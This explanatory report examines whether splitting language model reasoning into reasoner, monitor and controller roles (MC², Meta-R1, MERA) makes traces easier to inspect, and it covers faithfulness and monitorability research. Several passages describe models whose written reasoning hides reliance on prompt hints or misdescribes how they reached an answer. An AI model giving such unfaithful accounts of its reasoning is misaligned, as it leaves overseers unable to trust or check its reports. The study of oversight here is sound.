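# Reasoner, Monitor and Controller: Do Separate Roles Make Language Model Reasoning More Inspectable?

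## What are the reasoner, the monitor and the controller?

Large language models usually do better on hard problems if they write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some recent systems divide the work among three roles. A reasoner proposes a solution, a monitor checks the steps and reports suspected errors, and a controller decides whether to accept the attempt, patch it or start again. The same model can fill all three roles under different instructions. Developers hope this division will produce better answers, and they also argue that it leaves a written record that is easier to inspect than one long chain of thought.

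Suppose Mara buys six packs of four pens at 3 dollars a pen and pays with a 100-dollar note. Her change should be 28 dollars. A model working in a single stream might write: "Six packs of four is 24 pens. 24 times 3 is 62, so the change is 38. Hmm, that seems like a lot. 24 times 3 is 72, so 28." This is a monolithic chain of thought, in which solving, criticising and correcting run together in one unmarked text. The mistake is easy to find in four sentences. It is harder to find in ten thousand words with a dozen false starts, because a "hmm" may introduce a real check or may be a verbal habit, and nothing marks the point at which the model settled on an answer.

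With three labelled roles, the same sum might leave this record:

| Attempt | Reasoner | Monitor | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 × 3 = 62; 100 − 62 = 38 | Error suspected in the second step: 24 × 3 is 72 | Restart, and redo the second step |
| 2 | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 × 3 = 72; 100 − 72 = 28 | No error found | Accept |

The sequence of steps in one attempt is called a trajectory. The whole table is called an action-critique-correction trace. That name comes from *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents MC², a system built around these three roles.

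The single stream of reasoning came first. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that researchers in 2022 found that prompting models to work step by step improved their answers a good deal, and that simply telling them to think step by step was enough. Developers then trained models to work this way. In the prominent published recipes, the reward depends largely on a correct final answer, and the content of the working does not count. This training favours whatever working helps to produce correct answers, whether or not the working is itself correct.

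The text does affect what the model can compute, though. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, whereas written steps let the model store partial results and continue for as long as the problem requires. This is one reason to think a chain of thought could help explain how the model reached its answer.

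### Where the division comes from

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) proposed the split between doing and supervising as a framework for how people learn and remember. An object level does the thinking, and a meta level supervises it. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control carries down decisions to start, continue or stop. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. The meta level has a model of what the object level is doing, but not the reverse. In the pens example, the reasoner is the object level, and the monitor and controller share the meta level.

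Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as something that can be inaccurate. They compared a person's reports about their own mind to a telescope whose distortions one has to study before trusting the view. In an experiment they describe, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall all of them in a test, but they recalled 49%. The students decided when to stop by judging how well they had learned the items, and those judgements were wrong. A controller that relies on an inaccurate monitor has the same problem.

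Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the framework from memory to reasoning. They define meta-reasoning as the monitoring and control of reasoning and problem solving, and compare it to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and can switch the furnace on or off. In one of their examples, an engineer designing a bridge is only moderately confident in her first design, so she produces a second. Something about the second design bothers her. She realises that it exceeds the budget and calls a colleague about other materials.

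Much of their review concerns how unreliable these signals are. Answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are, and people who feel sure spend little time reconsidering. People also lower their standards over time. Those who at first hold out for an answer they trust will later give one in which they have as little as 20% confidence, even when they can say "I don't know". These findings don't show that language models have the same weaknesses. But a monitor in the theory's sense need not be reliable, so calling part of a language model system a monitor does not make it reliable.

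The framework in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) is the most literal translation of the theory into computing terms. Oh and Gobet wrote out the accounts of Nelson and Narens, and of the psychologist John Flavell, as algorithms for language models. They argue that existing methods start generating without first assessing the problem. A model that commits early to a poor approach seldom recovers, and they cite an estimate that this lowers accuracy by roughly 20%. So their monitor also works before the first attempt, judging how hard the problem is and which strategy might suit it. The auditing that the monitor does in the pens example falls mostly under what they call "verify". The algorithm also includes the falling standards that psychologists observe in people, because the confidence needed to accept an answer decays exponentially as failed attempts accumulate.

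Oh and Gobet offered no experiments. Oh (2025) ran a first test in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, using Flavell's version with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 659 grade-school word problems. It solved 75.4% of them, against 68.4% for the older method Self-Refine, but took 38% more time. The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one model and one kind of problem, with no repeated runs. The test also shows that a controller can be as simple as a single rule, which here stops the loop once the average of four scores that the model gives its own solution reaches 0.85.

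### Why monitoring and control can come apart

Nelson and Narens argued that control alone yields no information about the object level, so monitoring has to be a logically separate component. They also described a "spylike" mechanism, which has monitoring without control and so can't act on the information it receives, and its opposite, which issues commands but gets no feedback.

In the pens example, if the monitor reports that 24 × 3 is 72 and the controller accepts 38 anyway, the trace contains a correct diagnosis and a wrong answer. This is monitoring without control. People may do something similar. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which participants felt more strongly that they had made an error after wrong answers than after right ones. The participants could not correct their answers, so it is unclear whether the feeling would have led them to act.

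Control can also occur without monitoring. Suppose the controller always restarts twice, whatever the monitor reports. A restart in the record would then be no evidence that anything had gone wrong. The Reflexion paper, discussed below, mentions an earlier system of this kind, which retries for a fixed number of steps and never evaluates the result. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a test for language models based on the distinction between monitoring and control.

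The best argument for having three roles instead of two is that it helps a reader find out why a wrong answer got through. If a single critic both judges an attempt and decides what to do with it, the reader can't tell whether the critic missed the error or saw it and let it pass. Separate entries for the report and the decision show which happened, and the two failures need different repairs.

### The methods that came before

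Two methods from 2023 already had some of these parts. In the first, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it in light of the comments. Each rewrite draws on all the earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the comments contain a signal to stop. Across seven tasks the method improved results by about 20 points on average, but it barely helped in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weakness was in the comments, since ChatGPT's comment on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models and figures are long out of date, but they show that a loop of this kind can fail to improve answers when its monitor can't find errors.

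*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the three-way split. It has an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that writes a lesson for the next try. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator compared the answer with the known correct one. In a simulated household, it could be a hand-written rule that triggered if the Actor kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks. The loop runs until the Evaluator accepts an attempt, so judging the attempt and deciding whether to continue are one operation.

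Zhuang and colleagues complain that self-revision methods, among which they cite Self-Refine, often "entangle critique and correction into a single opaque stream". This is about half right for Self-Refine. The method uses separate prompts for the draft, the comments and the rewrite, so the outputs can be saved separately. But the comments themselves mix critique and correction. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be "actionable", so a typical comment states that the code is slow and then gives a faster formula. Reflexion's lessons similarly identify the faulty action and the one that should have replaced it. A reader therefore cannot easily separate a bad diagnosis from a bad remedy. Neither method has a controller that writes down its decision as a distinct step. The complaint is fully accurate only for the monolithic chain of thought, which has no divisions.

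Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one. It uses extra computation without any critic, so it is the natural baseline for comparison when someone credits a monitor with a gain in accuracy.

### Three tests of inspectability

In the rest of this report, a trace is inspectable to the extent that an outsider can find an error in it, attribute it to a role, and learn what actually produced the answer.

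Labels clearly help assign an error to a role. If the system had returned 38, the first row of the table would show whether the monitor had failed to flag 62 or the controller had overruled it. Locating an error is harder than the pens example suggests, because somebody still has to recognise the faulty step. Labels alone don't satisfy the last test, because they show which role wrote a passage but not whether the passage influenced the result.

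Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. One can test for faithfulness by changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes.

Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the model writes that 24 × 3 is 62 and uses the 62 to arrive at 38. If replacing the 62 with 72 would have changed its answer to 28, the trace is faithful but invalid. If the model instead copies the answer 28 from a note in the prompt and adds three correct lines of arithmetic that it never used, the trace is valid but unfaithful.

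The copied note is plausible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their chain of thought. It also cites evidence that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. Oh mentions a case even closer to the pens, in which a Claude model was asked how it did a simple addition and described a process that had not taken place inside it.

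*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how the prompt P influences the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the influence passes through the chain of thought C (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, a shortcut (P → A) bypasses the chain of thought. The paper separates several questions about these routes, which can give different results. Asking whether the chain of thought is *sufficient* to determine the answer would not detect the copied note, because the three lines of arithmetic do lead to 28. Asking whether it is *necessary* would detect the copying, because the model would still answer 28 if someone garbled the arithmetic.

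Validity is easier to measure, at least in an artificial setting. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic word problems. A program has access to every quantity in these problems and how each depends on the others, so it can check a written solution line by line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors in format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. In one example, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gives the right number, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

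In another experiment, the researchers trained models on solutions that belonged to other problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty they had trained on, mostly because they did well on the short ones. The researchers caution that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model, and they did not measure faithfulness.

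Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. In practice, researchers usually check whether an outside monitor can detect one particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. This monitor is separate from the monitor role inside the system, though they do similar jobs. The distinction between monitorability and faithfulness is not quite settled. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how well an observer can predict the model's answers to related questions, on the grounds that nobody can observe the internal computation directly.

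Researchers also disagree about whether a chain of thought must be faithful to be useful for monitoring. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* holds that it must, while *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) holds that it can provide useful evidence even if it does not explain how the model reached its answer. The second view seems right. If a model padded its working with invented steps whenever it copied an answer, the working would be unfaithful, but an observer could still learn to spot the padding.

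Even when a trace has relevant content, a monitor may not use it well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model analyse computer code for security flaws and then asked a jury of three other models to grade the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. It matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common grade would have matched in 53%. Across three models under study, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the model claimed that stray null characters would make a program overflow its memory. All three jurors accepted this, but the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so no overflow could occur that way.

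## How does a system with all three roles work?

The term action-critique-correction trace comes from MC², a system that keeps the reasoner, monitor and controller as separate steps. Zhuang and colleagues released it in April 2026, and a conference version followed in July. Their appendices include the prompts, the log format and one example run, so an outsider can compare the recorded run with the description of how the system should work.

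One language model fills all three roles without further training, and only the prompts differ. The system has two loops. An inner loop works on a single problem and produces the trace. An outer loop turns the traces of earlier problems into written lessons, which change the prompts for later problems.

The traces mainly serve the outer loop. To write a useful lesson, the system needs a record of "what failed and how it was corrected". Zhuang and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can read the stored lessons, but they designed the traces for a program to use, and their choice of measurements reflects this.

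### One round of the inner loop

Call the problem x, and number the rounds k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The reasoner receives the problem and the feedback u that the controller wrote after the previous round. In the first round there is no feedback. The reasoner produces an answer y and a trajectory τ:

(yₖ, τₖ) = Reasoner(x, uₖ₋₁)

The monitor receives the problem, the answer and the trajectory, and writes a report g:

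gₖ = Monitor(x, yₖ, τₖ)

The report begins with a prose explanation and ends with three fixed fields: whether the monitor found an error, the number of the faulty step, and a one-sentence description.

The controller receives everything so far and chooses an action a. Depending on the action, it also supplies a patched answer ỹ or feedback u for the next attempt:

(aₖ, ỹₖ, uₖ) = Controller(x, yₖ, τₖ, gₖ)

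The controller's prompt instructs it to choose one of three actions. If the reasoning has no meaningful issues, it should choose ACCEPT. If the issues are minor, it should choose PATCH, rewrite the solution itself and give the corrected answer. If they are major, it should choose RESTART. It must not then solve the problem, but should write a one-sentence plan that stays abstract and copies no expressions from the failed attempt. The loop stops at the first ACCEPT or PATCH, or after N rounds.

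The pens example from the previous section would probably run differently in MC². Writing 62 for 24 × 3 looks like a minor issue, so the controller would likely correct it and return its own answer, 28, without a second attempt. A patch ends the loop, so the monitor never audits the patched solution, and any new mistake the controller introduced would be returned unchecked.

The equations also limit what one attempt can pass on to the next. The monitor and the controller receive only the current attempt, and the reasoner receives only the feedback. If the system worked exactly like this, a reader trying to learn why the second attempt differed from the first would have only a sentence or so of feedback to examine.

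The printed prompts show a more complicated system. MC² handles problems in batches, and from the second batch onwards it makes an extra call to the model, prompted as a "meta-level coach", before the reasoner attempts each problem. The coach reads the problem, any recent feedback and the stored lessons, then writes the reasoner a guidance note of up to six bullet points. The reasoner's prompt has a slot for this note but none for the controller's own words. The monitor and the controller have coaches too, so a round can take six calls instead of three, and a bad hint may come from a coach rather than one of the three named roles. The first batch has no coaches, and the reasoner's prompt contains only the problem, so it is unclear how feedback reaches the reasoner after a restart.

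A smaller gap is that Zhuang and colleagues do not specify which answer the system submits when a run uses up all its rounds and the last action is RESTART. The controller's answer field is empty in that case, but the system must submit something, because 38.82% of the runs that failed to converge still counted as correct.

### What the trace contains

Zhuang and colleagues define the trace of a problem that took K rounds as the set

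T = {(yₖ, τₖ, gₖ, aₖ)}, for k = 0, …, K − 1, with K ≤ N

This covers the attempt, the critique and the decision. Oddly, it leaves out both ỹ and u, which are the correction. The log format in the appendix restores them, and it is the better guide to what a reader would have:

| Source | What the log keeps for each round |
|---|---|
| Reasoner | Final answer; full text of the solution |
| Monitor | Whether it found an error; location of the first major error; short description; explanation of the judgement; full text of the report |
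| Controller | Action; justification; suggestions after a RESTART; corrected reasoning after a PATCH; final answer after an ACCEPT or PATCH; full text of the decision |
| Coaches | Whether each role's prompt changed, which model changed it, and the prompt before and after |

The log is detailed enough for a program to sort thousands of runs by the short fields and for a person to go back to the full text of any run. It also keeps the rewritten prompts, so a reader could trace a bad hint to a coach.

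The monitor's fixed fields have room for only one faulty step. If a solution contains two unrelated mistakes, the fields will identify at most one of them, and the other will appear only if the monitor mentions it in its prose.

### How traces become lessons

After each problem, a script condenses the trace into a short record of the answers, reports and actions, with some quality tags. At the end of a batch, the system selects the runs in which the controller accepted the first attempt and those that used all N rounds and still ended in RESTART. The model uses these runs to write short lessons for each role on what to do and what to avoid. It also keeps exactly six general rules per role and revises them using the lessons from the last three batches. For each new problem, the system retrieves up to three lessons whose text most resembles the problem, and the coaches combine them with the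 rules.

Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sequence that begins 211, 375, 420, 523. Each later term equals the term just before it, minus the term two back, plus the term three back, minus the term four back. The task is to add the 531st, 753rd and 975th terms. Without lessons, the reasoner computed the fifth term as 67, decided that the sequence repeats about every 12 terms, and answered 294. With guidance to look for a repeating pattern and verify the computed values, it got the fifth term right (523 − 420 + 375 − 211 = 267) and found that the sequence repeats every 10 terms. The three terms therefore equal the first, third and fifth, and their sum is 211 + 420 + 267 = 898, which is correct.

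The lesson behind this guidance concerns a "4-term alternating-sign recurrence" and the sum of three terms with large indices. Zhuang and colleagues do not give the lesson's source, but it fits the problem so closely that it may come from an earlier attempt at the same problem. If it does, the example is evidence that the system does better on a second try, which is a weaker result than learning from other problems.

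The rule for selecting runs excludes any run in which the monitor found an error, the controller restarted and the next attempt succeeded, because such a run took more than one round and did not end in failure. It also excludes patched runs. By the published rule, then, the system writes no lessons from traces that contain a successful correction, although learning how errors get corrected was the reason for recording traces in this form.

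The lessons also draw on information about whether each answer was correct, which the main text plays down. According to the appendix, each record carries a tag of success or failure, which comes from comparing the submitted answer with the correct one. The model receives these records when it writes lessons, though it never sees the correct answer itself. The printed prompts for writing lessons have no slot for the tag, so its exact use is uncertain, but the sample lessons do begin with "Success" or "Failure". Zhuang and colleagues write that performance improves "even without access to ground-truth supervision". This is true of the rule for selecting runs, which uses only the number of rounds and the controller's actions. But the tags are a weak form of supervision, at one bit per problem, and a system working on problems with unknown answers would not have them.

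The coaches' notes are quite specific. GPT-5 judged that 91% of the reasoner's updated prompts, 96% of the monitor's and 98% of the controller's contained operations or checks that would materially help with the problem at hand. So the monitor has usually received advice about the particular problem before it reads a solution. This may well make it a better auditor, but it also makes it harder to credit the monitor alone when it catches an error.

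### A geometry problem, line by line

The appendix presents one run as a set of four summary cards. The problem is item 400 of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. A circle with centre Q has a radius of 14 inches, and the radii AQ and BQ form a right angle. Two semicircles that touch each other lie inside the quarter circle between these radii. The larger semicircle has AQ as its diameter, and the smaller one has its diameter along BQ, with one end at B. The task is to find the radius of the smaller semicircle.

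| Round | Reasoner | Monitor | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Error found at step 4: the equation 2r = 28 is incorrect and neglects how the semicircles are placed | RESTART: redefine the centres, and use the fact that the distance between them equals the sum of the radii |
| 2 | 14/3 | No error found: all steps are consistent and correct | ACCEPT |

The second attempt puts Q at (0, 0), A at (14, 0) and B at (0, 14). The larger semicircle has radius 7, so its centre is at (7, 0). The smaller one has an unknown radius r and reaches up to B, so its centre is a distance r below B, at (0, 14 − r). Since the semicircles touch from outside, the distance between their centres is 7 + r. Pythagoras' theorem gives the same distance from the coordinates:

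√(7² + (14 − r)²) = 7 + r

Squaring both sides gives

49 + 196 − 28r + r² = 49 + 14r + r²

The 49 and the r² cancel, leaving 196 = 42r, so r = 14/3, or about 4.67 inches. As a check, the smaller centre is 14 − 14/3 = 28/3 inches from Q, so the two centres and Q form a right triangle with sides 7, 28/3 and 35/3, a 3-4-5 triangle enlarged by 7/3. The hypotenuse equals the sum of the radii, 7 + 14/3 = 35/3.

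The second attempt is therefore valid in the sense of the previous section, meaning that its steps are correct and support its answer. The answer alone would not have shown this. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prints a model's working on the same problem. The model first divides 14 by 4 to get 7/2. It then calculates the area of a square inscribed in the large circle as 392 square inches, writes that the area is of little use, and ends with 14/3. Nothing about the square leads to that number. A benchmark that marks only final answers would give this solution the same credit as MC²'s.

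### Reading the record as an outsider

The record of item 400 shows what each role did. The reasoner gave a wrong answer, the monitor flagged it, the controller started a new attempt, and the new answer was right.

The location of the error is less clear. The monitor flags the equation 2r = 28, but that equation gives r = 14, and the reasoner answered 7. The reasoner may have written 2r = 28 and then made a second mistake that the monitor did not report. Or it may have written 2r + 2r = 28, as if two equal semicircles took up the combined 28 inches of AQ and BQ. That gives 7, but the monitor would then have misquoted the equation. The reasoner may also have found the radius of the wrong semicircle, since 7 is the radius of the larger one.

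The cards are not enough to answer this, because they summarise the first attempt without printing its steps. The full log should contain the steps, and a reader could probably use them to settle the question quickly. The version that Zhuang and colleagues published in July still has 2r = 28 next to an answer of 7. The monitor correctly flagged the attempt as wrong, but the published record does not show whether it identified the mistake that led to 7. The example also shows that short fields such as "Error at step 4" establish little without the text they refer to.

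A second oddity is the monitor's quality tag, which is "ok" although the rules in the appendix imply "good". The card's other ratings, B for the task and "good" for both the reasoner and the controller, follow the rules. A task gets a B if the system finished with an ACCEPT or PATCH after more than one round. The reasoner is good if that happened within two rounds, and the controller is good if it happened within three. For a run that finished in this way, the monitor is good if it found no error in its last report and poor if it still found one. It found none in its last report on item 400. Under the rule, "ok" would be possible here only if that report contained neither a yes nor a no.

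The July version has the same tag. Perhaps the program failed to read the field or ran a different version of the rule, or perhaps someone made a mistake preparing the card. The discrepancy doesn't affect the answer, but it matters a little for inspection because the tags are the part of the record meant to summarise how well each role did.

The rule itself is a bigger problem than the mismatch, because it compares the monitor's last report with how the run ended without checking whether the report was true. Suppose the monitor in the pens example flags 62 and the controller patches the answer to 28. The last report found an error, so the monitor counts as poor, although it did what it should. A monitor that never found any errors would count as good in every run that ended with an ACCEPT, including those with wrong answers. In item 400, the monitor's most useful act was to object in the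 first round, but the rule uses only its last report. The harm may be limited, since patched runs don't feed into the lessons. But anyone who used these tags to find the failing role could easily blame the wrong one.

It is also debatable which role solved item 400. The reasoner wrote the equation that gives 14/3, but the controller had already stated the key idea in words, that the distance between the centres equals the sum of the radii. The controller had instructions not to solve the problem itself, yet its suggestion gave a good part of the solution. The reasoner's second attempt follows the suggestion, so the suggestion may have caused the change, but the reasoner might have found the method by itself on a second try. One run isn't enough to determine which happened.

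### What the accuracy results support

Zhuang and colleagues tested MC² with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four benchmarks were MATH-500, 1,319 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 800 questions that require applying theorems (TheoremQA), and 100 rounds of the Game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. They ran each method three times and reported the average, and they rebuilt the competing methods so that they could score all answers the same way.

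MC² had the highest average in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but some margins were small. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it scored 93.07% against 91.93% for the best competing method, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The largest gain was on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o-mini scored 88.67% with MC² and 41.33% with the best competing method. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this gain to how much verification and backtracking the game requires. That is plausible, because checking whether an expression equals 24 is far easier than finding one. However, they did not test the components separately on this game, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the roles and how much from the lessons.

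They did separate the components on MATH-500 and TheoremQA, with two of the models. The table adds their results for majority voting with five samples:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, TheoremQA | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner alone | 72.67 | 44.04 | 84.40 | 54.33 |
| Majority vote of five | 78.93 | 46.92 | 87.93 | 55.25 |
| Reasoner with lessons, no other roles | 80.47 | 50.46 | 90.80 | 59.79 |
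| Three roles, no lessons | 79.20 | 47.38 | 91.33 | 59.62 |
| Three roles with a simpler memory | 82.80 | 51.75 | 92.60 | 62.21 |
| Full system | 85.13 | 55.96 | 93.07 | 64.88 |

With GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, adding a monitor and a controller raised accuracy by 6.5 points, but majority voting came within 0.3 points of the same accuracy, a difference of little more than one problem in 500. With Qwen3-8B, the three-role system beat majority voting by more than three points on both benchmarks.

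Lessons alone did about as well as the roles alone, scoring higher in three of the four columns and half a point lower in the other. The two seem to add to each other, since the full system beat the reasoner with lessons by 2 to 5.5 points. It isn't clear how the reasoner got its lessons in the variant without other roles, because the usual rule for selecting runs depends on the controller's actions. The paper also has no test of the lessons without the tag of success or failure, so some of the advantage over majority voting may come from information that the vote didn't have.

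On MATH-500 with GPT-4o-mini, the full MC² system generated about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with 3,200 for voting and 625 for a single chain of thought.

The single-chain baseline may be low. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report 78.2% for GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, 5.5 points higher than the 72.67% in the MC² paper and only a point below the score with three roles. Differences in prompts and scoring could explain the 5.5-point gap. Zhuang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find it in the expected place, so some of the benefit of extra rounds might come from better formatting. For Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, Yang and colleagues report 87.4%, against 84.40% in the MC² paper. With the three roles, that model reached 91.33%, which is still above the higher baseline.

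Zhuang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds, using the full system with GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500. Accuracy was 84.6% with a limit of two, 85.8% with three, 83.2% with four, 82.4% with five and 84.4% with six. The number of tokens rose with each increase, from about 1,430 to 1,950. In these runs, raising the limit beyond three therefore used more tokens without improving accuracy. The researchers suggest that later rounds may "over-correct" a nearly correct solution. But they ran each setting only once, and accuracy recovered at six, so the decline between three and five may be partly chance.

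In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini attempted the same 500 problems five times while the lessons accumulated. Accuracy rose from about 84% to 88%, and restarts fell from 33.1% to 30.8% of the controller's actions. This supports the claim that the lessons help, but it is weaker evidence about new problems, because after the first pass the system had already attempted every problem.

### What the experiments leave out

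All these figures measure whether the final answer was right. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the traces help anyone find an error or assign it to a role. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the published paper (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they reported that they had not used human annotators or done research with human subjects. They base their description of the traces as "attributable" on the design of the log and on examples like item 400.

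Zhuang and colleagues also didn't report how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms. The closest they came was an analysis of how runs ended, which pools six runs on MATH-500, three with GPT-4o-mini and three with Gemini-2.0-flash. Of the answers the system returned after a single round, 95.95% were correct. They take this as evidence that stopping early doesn't make the system less accurate, and they point out that the figure was about 94% even on the hardest problems.

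The six runs comprise 3,000 attempts at a problem, and the published percentages imply that about 2,570 of them ended after one round. About 104 of those ended with a wrong answer, which is nearly two in five of the system's roughly 272 final mistakes. The monitor may have missed these mistakes, or it may have flagged them and the controller accepted or wrongly patched them. The log shows which of these happened, and counting the cases would have been a good test of the three-way split. The paper doesn't report those counts or how many restarts discarded a correct answer.

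Zhuang and colleagues also omitted the comparison most relevant to the three-way split, which is with a two-role system where a single critic replaces the monitor and the controller. They compared one role with three, so their results do not show whether separating the monitor from the controller improves accuracy or makes failures easier to diagnose.

Finally, the models were weak by the standards of 2026. All four date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and Zhuang and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. With that mode on, Yang and colleagues report that the same model scored 97.4% on MATH-500 without a monitor, a controller or any lessons, more than four points above the full MC² system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because thinking mode can use far more text, with a limit of 32,768 tokens in their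 tests. Still, someone who cared only about accuracy would have chosen thinking mode, which produces the kind of long, unlabelled text that the three roles were meant to improve on. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the roles help a model in thinking mode. To make the system more efficient, they propose exploring "implicit chains of thought", which would leave less written reasoning for a monitor or a person to read.

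## Where else can the roles be separated?

MC² separates its roles by giving one model three prompts. Other designs separate them between two models, between labelled passages of one text, between a model and a small statistical rule, or between a proof's writer and its checker. This choice affects what a reader can learn afterwards. Useful points of comparison are what the monitor reads, what it outputs, who or what decides the next step, and what record remains.

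### A second model that interrupts

In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a second, much smaller model to supervise the reasoner. The reasoner is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 or 32 billion parameters, which writes a long chain of thought. The supervisor is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. Larger supervisors used more text, with little or no gain in accuracy.

Before the reasoner starts, the supervisor restates the problem as a list of known facts, goals and constraints, and rates its difficulty. The rating determines the style of reasoning the system requests and how long the reasoner may continue.

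The reasoner then writes in chunks of five paragraphs. After each chunk, a program counts two sets of words and symbols. One set is typical of derivations and includes "let", "therefore" and the equals sign. If it makes up more than 0.6% of the chunk, the supervisor looks for factual errors, such as a miscalculation or a broken constraint. The other set is typical of hesitation and includes "wait", "but" and "maybe". If it makes up more than 0.3%, the supervisor looks for flaws in method, such as going in circles or switching plans without carrying any out. If more than five chunks pass without a check, the supervisor looks for both kinds of problem.

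Dong and colleagues call the word counts an "anomaly-based" trigger, but ordinary mathematics will often exceed these thresholds. Two equals signs or a single "but" in a chunk of 300 tokens would be enough. A reader should therefore treat a check in the record more like a spot check than a sign of trouble.

The supervisor returns a structured verdict: OK or a warning, a confidence level, and a sentence or two of feedback. It sees only the current chunk and its own restatement of the problem. In the pens example, it could catch 24 × 3 = 62 in the chunk where the reasoner wrote it. If the reasoner carried the 62 into the next chunk, 100 − 62 = 38 would look correct to the supervisor.

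Meta-R1 delivers a warning by inserting advice into the reasoner's text. A language model normally assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Meta-R1 overrides these probabilities until the advice is complete, at each step giving the next token of the advice a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The reasoner then continues from the end of the advice.

A label marks the advice, so a reader can tell who wrote it. The advice's effect is harder to trace, because the reasoner is instructed to act on advice "without explicit acknowledgment". If the next lines correct the mistake, the reasoner may have been responding to the advice or may have been about to correct the mistake anyway. If the mistake remains, the text doesn't explain why the reasoner left it uncorrected.

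The stopping method is worse for a reader because it makes a stop imposed by a fixed limit look like the reasoner's own judgement. When the reasoner exceeds its budget (40 chunks for difficult problems, 30 for medium ones), the system inserts a sentence into the reasoner's text saying that the reasoner has finished thinking.

The 14-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7% with the smaller supervisor and to 87.0% with the larger one, and it used about a third fewer tokens. The interruptions explain only part of the improvement. When Dong and colleagues removed them but kept the planning and the stopping rule, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.8% on MATH-500 and from 95.9% to 94.5% on grade-school problems, and output got slightly shorter. They didn't report how often the warnings were right.

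### One model that alternates between reasoning and control

MERA separates the roles within a single text. It is meant to stop reasoning models from continuing long after they have reached a reliable answer. Ha, Pu and colleagues described the system in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

A model trained this way alternates between labelled reasoning passages, where it works on the problem, and control passages, where it assesses the work so far and says whether to continue, go back or stop. The control passages combine the jobs of monitor and controller. In the pens example, a reasoning passage might end with "24 times 3 is 62, so the change is 38", and the control passage might read "The second product looks wrong; recompute it before going on."

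Few existing texts have this form, so Ha and colleagues made their own from about 5,000 mathematics problems. They let an ordinary reasoning model work on a problem until it wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then wrote a control passage with an assessment and a suggestion, and the original model continued until the next such word. Ha and colleagues trained the reasoning model to imitate the resulting texts, including the labels.

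They then trained the control passages separately. The model samples several versions of a passage, and each version i receives a reward rᵢ. The training method compares each version with the rest of its group:

advantage of version i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With four versions and rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best version more likely and the worst less likely. A mask limits these updates to the tokens in control passages, so the reasoning passages don't weaken the training signal.

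The reward has two parts, one for using the labels correctly and one for similarity in meaning to a reference control passage, as judged by GPT-4o. Neither part checks whether the assessment is true, so if the reference wrongly approves a step, training rewards the model for approving it too.

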